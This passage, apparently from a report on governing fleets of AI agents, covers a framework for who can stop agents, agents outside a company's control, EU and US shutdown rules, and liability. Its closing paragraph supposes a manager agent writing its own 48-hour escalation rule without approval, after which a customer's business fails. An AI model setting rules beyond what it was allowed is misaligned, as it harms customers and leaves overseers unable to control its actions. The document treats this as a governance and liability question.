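All of these safeguards are easier when one company runs every agent. The framework that Reid and colleagues published in August 2026 sorts fleets by how much governance their agents have in common.

| Setting | Shared governance | Who can stop an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | That organisation |
| Federated | Several organisations accept common rules, as on a marketplace | Each organisation stops its own, and the shared platform can act under the rules |
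| Open | No central authority, only voluntary standards | Each organisation stops its own |

The support desk can come to include agents that the company doesn't govern, without anyone deciding that it should. This happens when a customer sends an AI assistant to ask for a refund, because the manager agent's rules and budgets don't apply to that assistant. The desk can halt its own 30 agents, but it can't take back a commitment that one of them has made to the assistant. Even if the agents communicate through a form with fixed fields, they may misunderstand each other, because the sender and receiver can interpret "deadline" differently.

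Reid and colleagues list possible controls and who could apply each one, but leave the choice to the organisation. They compare shared rules to those of aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore is routine because both countries follow a common framework. But both countries also have regulators and air traffic controllers, whereas two companies' agents may have only a contract.

### What the law says so far

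The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt a safety policy, according to Fortune (2026). This duty applies to companies such as OpenAI, not to a software company that rents a model to run its support desk. Article 93 of the Act, which concerns the European Commission, has been in force since 2 August 2026. Alex Goryachev (2026) lists it among current efforts to establish who can shut down an AI system.

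A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require a means of shutting down powerful AI systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. A member of the House of Representatives introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee on 4 September. OpenAI's Control Room is therefore the company's own safeguard and does not implement the bill.

Liability is less clear. Tort law, which covers compensation for harm, already applies in principle, but the think tank interface says in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) that it remains to be seen how tort doctrines will apply to autonomous agents. The think tank recommends following Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. An agent's developers would likewise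 take on more responsibility as its user loses control.

A fleet of agents can change its own structure after the developer has delivered it. If a manager agent writes a rule that lets support cases wait 48 hours before they are escalated, and a customer's business fails during the wait, neither the model's developer nor the company's head of support wrote that rule. But the company decided to let an agent write rules without approval, and it could have capped the wait at 24 hours. A written limit that names the person who set it would at least show a court who decided what the agent could do without approval.
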